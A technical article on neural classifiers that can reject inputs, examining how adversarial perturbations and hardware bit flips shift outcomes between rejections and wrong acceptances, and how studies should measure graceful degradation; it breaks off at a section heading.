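# Rejection as a safe failure mode for neural classifiers under adversarial inputs and hardware bit flips

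## Classifiers that can decline to answer, and what disturbs them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a camera image "stop sign" or "speed limit", or a record of network traffic "normal" or "attack". Most classifiers return a label for every input, even when the evidence for it is weak. A classifier with a reject option can instead return no label and pass the input to the surrounding system, which may consult another sensor or call a human. Chow and Hellman studied such classifiers as early as 1970. Interest has revived as neural networks move into cars, railways and hospitals, where a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one.

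An attacker can alter the input to such a network, or a hardware fault can alter the numbers it computes with. In either case, the classifier may reject the input or accept it with a wrong label. Rejection works as a safety measure only if rejections become common under these disturbances while wrong labels stay rare.

### From class scores to a refusal

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by stored numbers called weights, sums the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive shares that add up to one:

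p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network returns the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) splits a classifier that can decline to answer into a predictor, which produces the label, and a rejector, which decides whether to output it. The simplest rejector rejects every label whose confidence is below a fixed confidence threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists this rule, under the name softmax response, as the traditional baseline. In an example from *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025), a network labels a traffic record "normal" with confidence 0.91. The system rejects this label at a threshold of 0.99 and outputs it at 0.9 or 0.7.

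With a reject option, each input is classified correctly, classified wrongly or rejected. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but increases rejections, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) recommends plotting this trade-off as a curve. Rejecting every input would eliminate errors but make the classifier useless. A fair test must therefore fix the threshold before the disturbance begins, because a tester who could change it afterwards could reach any error rate by rejecting more inputs. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) sets the threshold on undisturbed inputs so that it rejects at most 1% of those the network classifies correctly, then measures errors under attack.

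The weak point of confidence-based rejection is the confidence score. Softmax shares add up to one whatever the input, so even a meaningless image receives a "most likely" class, sometimes with a large share. A confidence of 0.94 does not guarantee that 94 of 100 such answers are right; calibration methods try to bring the two numbers together. Khokhar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some common types of network almost always produce high confidence on inputs far from their training data, which they should ideally reject.

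### Two meanings of "false positive"

Advocates of rejection sometimes say that as conditions worsen, rejections should rise instead of false positives. "False positives" is ambiguous here because different authors count different things as positive. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector of manipulated inputs. Its false positives are clean inputs that the detector rejects, and its thresholds are set so that this happens to about 5% of clean inputs. *When Not to Classify* (2017) discusses access control and defines "false positives" as "invalid accesses", meaning impostors who get in. Stutz and his co-authors (2020) count clean inputs with correct labels as positives, so a false positive in their work would be a wrong answer that passes the threshold.

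An engineer who lowers the false positive rate in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's sense loosens the rejection rule and lets more wrong answers through, which raises the false positive rate in the access-control sense. Two plainer terms avoid confusing these senses. A wrong acceptance is a wrong label that the classifier does not reject. A false alarm occurs when a detector flags an input or device that has nothing wrong with it.

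### Why a missing answer is often easier to handle

The preference for rejection comes from dependability engineering, which studies how systems fail. Engineers in this field distinguish content failures, where a component delivers wrong information, from omissions, where it delivers nothing. They call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in limited, known ways, such as by producing no output instead of arbitrary output. Designers can plan for a missing output, but a wrong value that looks correct will be used by the rest of the system.

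Khokhar and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers, where the component around the network should turn as many misclassifications as it can into omissions. The response to an omission depends on the vehicle. A car that cannot read a sign may query its position data, alert the driver or brake, provided the rejection comes early enough. Railway control systems already treat a component that produces no output for several cycles as faulty and stop the train safely, so a rejecting classifier fits in easily. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the surrounding system has to carry on without the answer, and the safety of a rejection depends on the fallback. Rejecting correct answers also reduces availability in any of these vehicles.

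Graceful degradation in such a classifier means that as a disturbance grows, correct answers fall gradually and rejections mainly replace them, while wrong acceptances stay rare. This cannot be judged from accuracy alone. Suppose accuracy drops from 95% to 60%. If the classifier now rejects 38% of inputs and wrongly accepts 2%, it has degraded gracefully. If it rejects 5% and wrongly accepts 35%, it has become dangerous, even though its accuracy is the same. Some studies of attacked inputs report all three shares, including *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023). Studies of hardware faults mostly report only accuracy.

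### Inputs that an opponent has altered

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. Given an input x with the correct label y, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, so that the network assigns x + δ to a class other than y. For images, size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a difference a person would hardly notice.

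Most attacks find δ using the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, pulling the result back inside the budget after each one.

A fixed confidence threshold gives an ordinary network little protection against adversarial inputs. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 95.36% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.22% after a ten-step PGD attack. They then applied a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. Accuracy on the attacked images that passed the threshold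 was 0.18%, though this figure does not show how many images were rejected. They explain that standard networks tend to assign high confidence, 0.95 for instance, to clean and attacked inputs alike.

An attacker who knows the rejection rule can do more damage with an adaptive attack, which is designed to get past that rule. Ordinary PGD lowers the confidence in the true class. With ten classes, the remaining confidence may be spread over several wrong classes, leaving each below the rejection threshold. The adaptive attack that Stutz and colleagues use against their own defence instead maximises the confidence in a single wrong class. A rejection rule tested only against attacks designed without knowledge of it has therefore not been seriously tested.

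### Bits that flip in the hardware

Hardware stores each weight and activation as a string of bits, and a bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) lists ionising radiation, temperature swings and low supply voltage among the causes. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) adds ageing and errors in writing to memory. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a flip changes a result without raising a warning.

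Designers knowingly accept bit flips when they lower a chip's voltage to save power, which varies with the square of the voltage. Below a certain minimum voltage, memory errors grow exponentially as the voltage falls. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, estimate that tolerating a bit error rate of 1% saves roughly 30% of the memory's energy. The bit error rate is the probability that any given stored bit flips. Researchers usually set this rate themselves and corrupt the bits in software or in a device to see how the network responds, a procedure called fault injection.

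How much one flip matters depends on which bit it hits. The standard 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. It spends one bit on the sign, eight on an exponent e and 23 on a fraction f, and it encodes the value ±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 127). The weight 0.5 has e = 126 and f = 0. A single flip turns it into one of the following, among others:

| Bit that flips | Weight afterwards |
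|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The direction of a flip also matters. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, which usually does limited harm, while changing it from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight. Trained weights are small. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh found only two weights outside the range from −2 to 2 in four widely used image networks, and the top exponent bit is 0 for any number inside that range. The most destructive flip is therefore possible in practically every weight. The same flip turns a weight of exactly 1.0 into infinity, and arithmetic with infinities soon yields "not a number", the code for an undefined result. An undefined confidence is neither above nor below any threshold,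 so whether the system rejects the input depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison.

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, measured how the effect of a flip depends on its bit position in a language model answering four-way multiple-choice questions. The model used a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits. Flips confined to the sign or the fraction had no marked effect on accuracy until the bit error rate reached 10⁻⁵. With flips confined to the top exponent bit, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in one trial in 100 at a rate of 10⁻¹², where the average trial contains 0.15 flipped bits. They scored accuracy and gave the model no reject option, so it is unknown how many of the wrong answers a threshold would have caught.

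A bit flip can change a floating-point weight far more than an integer one. To save memory and energy, many devices store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127 and multiply it by a scale factor, the quantisation step, to recover the real value. As *SANAI* (2026) explains, a flip in bit j, counting from zero at the low end, changes the stored integer by 2^j, so one flip moves a weight by between 1 and 128 steps. With a step of 0.004, for example, a weight of 0.2 is stored as 50. A flip in the lowest bit gives 51, or 0.204. A flip in the top bit gives −78, or −0.312, which has the wrong sign and size but is still an ordinary value for a weight. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports physical experiments in which electromagnetic pulses increased the range of the 32-bit floating-point weights by a factor of about 10³⁹, while the scale factor kept the 8-bit weights within bounds.

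A bounded error can still be large. The formula that Bacellar and colleagues derive for independent flips gives an 8-bit weight a standard error of about 15 steps at a bit error rate of 1%, with the top bit accounting for three quarters of the variance. In experiments with low-voltage errors by Stutz and colleagues, the errors from flips at that rate were larger than the weights themselves, whereas the error from rounding to 8 bits was negligible.

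A whole layer often shares one scale factor, which devices may keep in floating point. A bit flip in that factor rescales every weight in the layer at once, and the advantage of integers is lost. Such flips are rare, since in a layer of one million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset make up about five in every million stored bits.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Bit flips caused by radiation or ageing are untargeted, but an attacker may choose which bits to flip. Rowhammer, which *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes as the most widely studied software method, repeatedly reads chosen rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. It requires no physical access to the machine. Stutz and colleagues model random and adversarial flips separately. In the random case, every bit flips with probability p. In the adversarial case, someone with full knowledge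 of the network chooses which bits to flip to do the most damage, up to a set number of bits and at most one per weight.

Chosen bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. Up to 320 chosen flips pushed the test error of a network without the proposed defences above 90%, the error expected from guessing among ten classes. Random flips at a rate of 0.05%, which would mean about 4,000 flips in a network of one million 8-bit weights, raised the error of a conventionally quantised network only from 4.36% to 5.51%. Both results count wrong labels with no option to reject. Tolerance of random flips, which are the main concern in what follows, is therefore no evidence of safety against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. An attacker who lowers the supply voltage falls between the two cases, because the flips are caused deliberately but their positions are largely random.

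The memory cells that fail at low voltage vary unpredictably from chip to chip, but on a given chip the same cells fail again at every lower voltage, so the same damaged weights can affect one input after another. Flips are also not always independent. Stutz and colleagues show a chip whose errors run along columns. Bacellar and colleagues list stuck cells, failed word lines and bursts as faults that affect neighbouring bits together. They treat the model of independent flips as a first approximation, and warn that correlated faults can distort a whole layer more often than it predicts.

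## How graceful failure is measured

To tell graceful failure from dangerous failure, a study has to record whether the classifier's label for each input was right and whether the classifier rejected that input. This gives four possible outcomes. Most measures in this field are ratios of the counts of these outcomes, and they can give very different results for the same classifier.

### Four outcomes instead of two

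Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, start from a classifier that answers every input, with accuracy α and error rate e = 1 − α. (They write ε for the error rate, which is also the usual symbol for an attack budget.) Adding a rejector splits both numbers:

| Share of all inputs | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
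|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | a: accepted correct answers | w: wrong acceptances | 1 − r |
| Rejected | n: needless rejections | c: caught errors | r |
| Total | α | e | 1 |

So α = a + n and e = c + w. A rejector that only blocks labels cannot raise a above α. It can help only by moving errors from w to c, and it should avoid moving right answers from a to n. To fill in the table, a tester must also log the label the classifier would have given to each rejected input. Without those labels, the tester knows only the sum n + c.

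Khokhar and colleagues add two ratios to this table:

error drop = c / e

share of rejections that were errors = c / r

One recommendation is to maximise the error drop while keeping the share of rejected predictions that were wrong high enough. The error drop is not sufficient on its own, because a system that rejects everything scores 100%.

### The accounting applied

Khokhar and colleagues measured rejections directly, on tables of machine records and on images. The tables came from network traffic (CICIDS18), a control system with air and oil leaks (MetroPT) and a system with nine kinds of error (ARANCINO). The classifiers only had to separate normal records from abnormal ones. To simulate unexpected anomalies, the team removed some kinds of anomaly from the training data but kept them in the test data, where they made up 20% of the CICIDS18 records, 12% of MetroPT and 8% of ARANCINO.

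They tried three simple rejectors. An output check rejects labels with confidence below 0.8. An input check uses a second, separately trained model to screen the records. A safety wrapper combines the two and rejects a label if either check fails. These are the results for a wrapped random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees:

| Data | Errors before (e) | Wrong acceptances after (w) | Rejected (r) | Error drop | Share of rejections that were errors |
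|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 79.3% | 43.9% |
| MetroPT | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| ARANCINO | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 77.7% | 52.3% |

On MetroPT, the wrapper rejected nearly all the errors and almost no correct answers. On CICIDS18, it cut errors to a fifth of their previous level, but more than half of the answers it rejected were correct. The share of inputs that received an accepted, correct answer fell from 87.7% to 75.2%.

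The input check accounted for almost all of this result. By itself, the 0.8 confidence threshold rejected 0.1% of the CICIDS18 records and caught 0.3% of the forest's errors, because the forest's confidence was nearly always above 0.8. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical classifier, the same threshold on the same data rejected 62.1% of records and caught 93.1% of errors. A threshold therefore has to suit the classifier. Khokhar and colleagues chose 0.8 after seeing their results, which is acceptable in a demonstration but would invalidate a safety test.

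For images, the experiment used unfamiliar inputs made by rotating pictures, shifting colours, adding noise, generating new pictures with a neural network and applying FGSM, a one-step gradient attack. These inputs made up a fifth of each test set. An output check on one network rejected 90% of the unfamiliar images in FER2013, a seven-class collection, but only 32% in a collection of flowers and 26% in one of food. These figures combine FGSM with the harmless alterations, so they do not show how many attacked images got through. The experiment shows that rejectors can turn errors into rejections on unfamiliar data. But it used FGSM at only one strength and injected no hardware faults, so it does not show what happens as an attack or a bit error rate grows.

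### Three measures and a price

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, propose three measures, which translate into the letters above as follows:

nonrejected accuracy = a / (1 − r)

classification quality = a + c

rejection quality = (c / n) / (e / α)

Nonrejected accuracy is the chance that an accepted label is correct. Classification quality is the share of all inputs for which the system either accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one. Rejection quality is the odds of error among rejected inputs divided by the odds of error among all inputs. A value of 1 is no better than rejecting at random, and the value is infinite if the system rejects some errors and no correct answers.

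On CICIDS18, the wrapped forest has a nonrejected accuracy of 96.8%, a classification quality of 85.0% and a rejection quality of about 5.6. Without the wrapper, the forest's classification quality is 87.7%, equal to its accuracy. The wrapper therefore lowered classification quality, although it removed four in five errors.

The conflict disappears once a rejection has a price. Condessa and his co-authors charge 0 for an accepted correct answer, 1 for a wrong acceptance and ρ for a rejection, with ρ between 0 and 1. The average cost is then

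w + ρr

Answering every input gives a loss of e, and using the rejector gives a loss of w + ρr. Since e − w = c, the rejector has the lower loss when ρ < c / r, where c / r is the share of rejections that were errors. The wrapper therefore reduces loss on CICIDS18 if a rejection is less than 0.44 times as bad as a wrong answer, and on MetroPT for almost any ρ below 1. Comparing classification quality is equivalent to setting ρ to one half, which is why the wrapper did worse on that measure on CICIDS18. For a train that can stop safely, ρ may be far below one half, while for an aircraft with no fallback it may be close to 1.

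Condessa and colleagues also prove that nonrejected accuracy, classification quality and the rejected fraction r together determine all four cells of the table. Multiplying nonrejected accuracy by 1 − r gives a. Subtracting a from 1 − r gives w, subtracting a from classification quality gives c, and subtracting c from r gives n. Nonrejected accuracy alone is not enough, so the 0.18% that Pang and colleagues measured on attacked photographs does not determine how many photographs were rejected.

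### Sweeping the threshold

Machine-learning researchers more often use the terms coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, 1 − r. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers, w / (1 − r), or one minus the nonrejected accuracy. Plotting these two values as the threshold moves from strict to lenient gives the risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and a colleague. A good confidence score keeps the risk low until coverage is nearly complete.

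Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, known as AURC. An error adds to this area at every confidence threshold low enough to accept it. If a fraction g of all inputs have confidence at least as high as the error's, the error has a weight of −ln g. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. The weight rises with confidence, from 0.69 for an error at the middle of the ranking (g = 0.5) to 4.6 for one at the top 1% mark (g = 0.01).

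In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting and show that AURC can get worse when the classifier or its confidence ranking gets better. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, w, which is the share of all inputs that are accepted and misclassified. An error then contributes 1 − g to the area, or 0.5 and 0.99 in the two cases above, and the area is the average rate of undetected failures. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the switch substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the data sets.

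AURC weights confident errors heavily because it divides by the small number of inputs accepted at strict thresholds. A safety engineer might also want these errors to weigh heavily, since no usable threshold stops them, but AURC's weights don't depend on how much harm an error does. Both areas help in choosing a confidence score during development, but they average over thresholds that the deployed system will never use. Once the threshold is fixed, the relevant number is w at that threshold, measured at each level of disturbance.

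### Scoring a classifier against an attacker

An attacker chooses the worst input within reach, so measures of robustness to attack take a maximum over perturbations instead of an average. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the robust error with detection, which he calls robust risk with detection. An input x with true label y counts as an error if either condition holds:

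- the classifier does not label the clean input x as y, or
- for some altered input x′ within distance ε of x, the classifier returns a label other than y without rejecting.

The measure is the share of inputs that count as errors. Rejecting a clean input is an error, so a system that rejects everything has an error rate of 100%. Rejecting an altered input is not counted as an error, however slight the alteration.

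Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, show what can go wrong when a classifier may reject altered inputs without penalty. They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a 2020 method by Stutz and colleagues, on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4. The trained network rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust error with detection was 24.5%, which they consider very good. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, they found an alteration of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, that caused a rejection. An attacker could have made the network reject nearly every digit with changes far too small to justify rejection.

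Their total robust loss puts a price on such rejections. For each input, the attacker picks the altered version x′ that costs the most:

- 1 if the classifier accepts x′ with a wrong label,
- ℓ(d) if it rejects x′, where d is the distance from x to x′,
- 0 if it labels x′ correctly.

The loss is the average of these worst-case penalties. The function ℓ gives the penalty for rejecting an input at distance d from the clean one. It starts at 1 for a clean input and never rises with distance. One version is a step, which equals 1 up to some fraction of the budget ε and 0 beyond it. Another is a ramp, (1 − d/ε)^t. With t = 1, the penalty for rejecting an input altered by a quarter of the budget is 0.75.

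Different users will penalize rejections differently, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of the error rate against q, a fraction of the budget ε. At each q, an input counts as an error if any alteration up to qε leads to a rejection or a wrong label, or if any alteration up to ε leads to a wrong acceptance. At q = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and at q = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, which counts every rejection as a mistake. The total robust loss for any suitable penalty function can be calculated from the curve. For the ramp with t = 1, it is the curve's average height. Chen and colleagues also built a training method around this loss.

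### What fault studies count

Studies of hardware faults have their own standard measure, the silent data corruption (SDC) rate: the share of faults that change the output without a warning. In an ordinary program any difference from the fault-free output counts. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, adapted the idea to classifiers, which output a ranking of labels. They compare each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same network on the same input, and distinguish four events:

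| Event | What the fault changes |
|---|---|
| SDC-1 | The top label differs from the fault-free top label |
| SDC-5 | The top label is not among the fault-free top five |
| SDC-10% | The top label's confidence moves by more than 10% |
| SDC-20% | The top label's confidence moves by more than 20% |

In one study, researchers simulated chips running four image networks and injected 3,000 random faults into each kind of storage element in the arithmetic units, one fault per run. In AlexNet, an early image network, 0.38% of faults changed the top label when the chip used 32-bit floating-point numbers, compared with 7.19% when it used a fixed-point format with a needlessly wide range.

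None of the four events involves the true label, so a fault that corrects a wrong prediction counts as a corruption, while a prediction that is wrong both before and after the fault does not. Some studies avoid this. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Chai et al., 2026), for example, counts only outputs that were correct without the fault and incorrect with it.

These measures also do not account for rejections. If a system rejects labels with confidence below 0.9, a fault that changes the label and leaves a confidence of 0.3 still counts as SDC-1, although the system would have rejected the result. When a fault keeps the right label but lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.6, it causes a needless rejection but does not count as SDC-1. The two confidence events would count that drop, but they also count rises, and they do not show whether the confidence crossed a threshold. An SDC-1 rate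 therefore does not show how many of the changed labels a rejector would have caught.

The closest thing to a rejection in this literature is the detectable uncorrectable error. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) records one whenever an activation is infinite or "not a number". These errors made up fewer than 1% of its memory faults, and the paper then sets them aside to focus on silent changes. An infinite activation is a safe failure only if the system checks for it and withholds the label.

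Many fault studies also report only averages. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of anomaly detection on satellites, averages the SDC rate over all experiments and random seeds. It does this in two ways, using either the same set of correctly classified samples for every model or each model's own set, and neither average shows the effect of the worst fault pattern.

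Studies that add a fault detector report its precision and recall. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), where an activation outside its normal range raises the alarm, precision is the share of alarms that accompany a changed label, and recall is the share of changed labels that raise an alarm. If every alarm leads to a rejection, precision corresponds to c / r and recall to c / e. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, define precision differently, dividing by all injected faults instead of all alarms, and report 90.2%. If that figure means the detector needlessly flagged 9.8% of injected faults, most of its alarms may still have been needless. For example, if 10 of 1,000 faults change the label, a detector that flags 9 of those and 98 harmless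 ones would have a precision of 90.2% by this definition and 8.4% by the usual one.

### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. Two classifiers, Alder and Birch, receive the same 1,000 inputs under no disturbance, a moderate disturbance and a severe disturbance. Their thresholds stay fixed throughout.

| Inputs out of 1,000 | None, both | Moderate, Alder | Moderate, Birch | Severe, Alder | Severe, Birch |
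|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers (a) | 940 | 760 | 760 | 450 | 450 |
| Needless rejections (n) | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught errors (c) | 30 | 180 | 40 | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong acceptances (w) | 20 | 20 | 160 | 50 | 450 |

We calculate the measures from these counts. For the SDC-1 rate, we assume that the disturbance is a set of bit flips that changes only labels that were correct before.

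| Measure | None, both | Moderate, Alder | Moderate, Birch | Severe, Alder | Severe, Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if forced to answer (α) | 95% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| SDC-1 rate | 0% | 15% | 15% | 45% | 45% |
| Rejected (r) | 4% | 22% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| Coverage | 96% | 78% | 92% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong acceptances (w, generalised risk) | 2% | 2% | 16% | 5% | 45% |
| Error drop | 60% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 10% |
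| Share of rejections that were errors | 75% | 81.8% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Nonrejected accuracy | 97.9% | 97.4% | 82.6% | 90% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 2.1% | 2.6% | 17.4% | 10% | 50% |
| Classification quality | 97% | 94% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Rejection quality | 57 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Average cost at ρ = 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.470 |

Alder and Birch have the same accuracy and SDC-1 rate at every disturbance level, but under the severe disturbance Birch outputs nine times as many wrong labels as Alder. A fault study that reported only accuracy and the SDC-1 rate would not show this difference.

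Birch rejects fewer inputs, so it has higher coverage. Alder does better on all the other measures, but some of them are misleading about how it changes. Alder's rejector catches a larger share of the errors than before, yet its rejection quality falls from 57 to 9. This happens because errors become more common among all inputs, with the odds of error rising from 1:19 to 1:1. The error drop, in contrast, understates the deterioration. It stays at 90% from the moderate to the severe level, while the number of wrong acceptances (w) rises from 20 to 50 and selective risk rises from 2.6% to 10%. Both increases show that Alder, too, is becoming less safe.

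For the attack measures, the moderate level is an attack at half the budget and the severe level is an attack at the full budget. We assume that no other perturbation is more damaging, and that an input, once rejected or wrongly accepted, stays that way as the attack grows. The ordinary robust error at full budget is 55% for both classifiers, because every rejection counts as a mistake. The robust error with detection counts the 60 inputs that did not get a correct answer even when clean, plus the inputs that the attack turns into wrong acceptances. The attack does this to 30 inputs for Alder and 430 for Birch, so their robust errors with detection are 9% and 49%.

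If a rejection incurs the full loss up to half the budget and none beyond it, each classifier has already lost 240 inputs at half budget. Between half and full budget, Alder adds 30 wrong acceptances and Birch adds 290, so their total robust losses are 27% and 53%. Alder still does better, but its lead is smaller because it is now penalized for rejecting inputs that the attacker altered only moderately. Computing the two area measures requires the confidence of every answer, which these counts don't include.

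### What a fair test needs

The tester should set the rejection threshold on clean data that is separate from the test data, and not change it afterward. Setting every system's threshold by the same rule, such as the 1% limit that Stutz and colleagues use, makes the systems comparable before any disturbance is introduced.

Rejections and wrong acceptances should be plotted as separate curves against the attack budget or the bit error rate. The curves need several disturbance levels because Alder's wrong acceptances do not rise between no disturbance and the moderate level, but do rise beyond it. Separating rejections that caught an error from those that were needless shows whether the rejector is detecting errors or just rejecting more inputs of every kind.

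Testing against random faults requires many fault patterns, with the worst results reported beside the mean. In the language-model trials by Ko and colleagues, flips in the top exponent bit reduced accuracy to chance in one trial out of 100, which would barely change the mean. Ruling out rare collapses also takes many trials. If 300 random patterns produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing against attacks requires an adaptive attack, followed by a second search for the smallest change that forces a rejection.

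Finally, the score must penalize rejecting everything. A system that rejects every input has no wrong acceptances and a perfect error drop, and its nonrejected accuracy is undefined because it accepts nothing. Under the severe disturbance in the example, its classification quality would be 50%, the same as Birch's. At ρ = 0.2, its average loss would be 0.20, worse than Alder's 0.15 but much better than Birch's 0.47. If a rejection does that little harm, switching Birch off would be safer than running it. At ρ = 0.6, rejecting everything would give an average loss of 0.60, worse than Birch's 0.51. Because the ranking depends on ρ, the loss assigned to a rejection has to come from the application and be stated before the test.

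## Theory: when disturbance leads to rejection and when to error

### Chow's rule

Once a rejection has a price, the best rule for rejecting follows in a few lines. As before, a correct answer costs 0, a wrong acceptance costs 1 and a rejection costs ρ. Let P be the probability that the most likely class is the right one for a given input. Answering with that class costs 1 − P on average, and rejecting costs ρ. It is cheaper to reject when

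1 − P > ρ, which is the same as P < 1 − ρ.

The overall loss is the average over all inputs, so a classifier minimizes it by answering or rejecting each input according to which has the lower expected loss. This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* traces to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to ρ = 0.1, where ten rejections add as much loss as one wrong answer. With two classes, P is at least one half, so rejecting never reduces the expected loss if ρ is above one half.

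*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold P falls. With ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the rule treats inputs with P = 0.88 and P = 0.96 alike. An error in P changes the decision only if it moves P across the threshold.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show how errors in a classifier's estimated probabilities can undermine a single reject threshold. In their example, two classes have overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Where they overlap, the classifier overestimates the probability of one class, so it accepts inputs it should reject, and underestimates the probability of the other, so it rejects inputs it should accept. Raising the threshold reduces the wrong acceptances but increases the wrong rejections,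 and no single value restores the best trade-off. A separate threshold for each class does restore it in this example. Separate thresholds also gave higher accuracy at reject rates up to 20% on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland. However, they chose all the thresholds on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

Separate thresholds can correct an error that stays the same after the engineers measure it. An attack or a bit flip introduces a new error after that measurement. The threshold is still 0.9, but the score the system compares with it no longer reflects the probability that the classification is correct.

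### A model with two classes

In a small example with invented numbers, a network chooses between two classes and assigns the correct one a probability P. The log-odds z = ln(P / (1 − P)) equal the correct class's logit minus the other's. Without disturbance, z = 4, so P = 0.982. A confidence threshold of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of ln 9 = 2.197. The network therefore accepts a correct answer when z is above 2.197, accepts a wrong one when z is below −2.197, and rejects the input when z is in between.

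Suppose that a random disturbance adds Gaussian noise to z, with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

| σ | Accepted correct answers | Rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 3.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 18.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 67.4% | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 16.1% | 26.8% |
| 20 | 53.6% | 8.6% | 37.8% |

At σ = 2 the network degrades gracefully, with more than 180 rejections for every wrong acceptance. At σ = 10 wrong acceptances outnumber rejections. The rejection rate peaks at about 27% near σ = 3.8, then falls as the noise grows, because the rejection band has a fixed width and strong noise scatters z far beyond it on both sides. With extremely strong noise, the network rejects almost nothing and is right half the time. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a falling rejection rate that the disturbance has passed.

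A stricter threshold prevents few errors under strong noise. Raising it to 0.95 reduces wrong acceptances at σ = 10 only from 26.8% to 24.4%, but increases rejections at σ = 2 from 18% to 30%.

If an opponent, rather than noise, can shift z by any amount up to B, the opponent can force a rejection once B exceeds 1.80. The opponent can force a wrong acceptance only once B exceeds 6.20, so between those values the worst outcome is a rejection.

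The size of B depends on how the network combines its inputs. If z is a weighted sum of pixel values, B equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.1, ε = 8/255 gives B = 9.6, which is more than enough to move z across the band. If the same pixel changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the shift in z has a standard deviation of only 0.17.

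Rejection prevents errors from disturbances that are small compared with the distance from the clean score to the far edge of the rejection band, but larger ones can push the score past the band. *Classification with Reject Option* separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to several classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs from regions with little or no training data. A confidence threshold provides only ambiguity rejection. An input that the opponent has moved from z = 4 to z = −5.6 no longer looks ambiguous, so only some other check could catch it.

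### What a wider band costs

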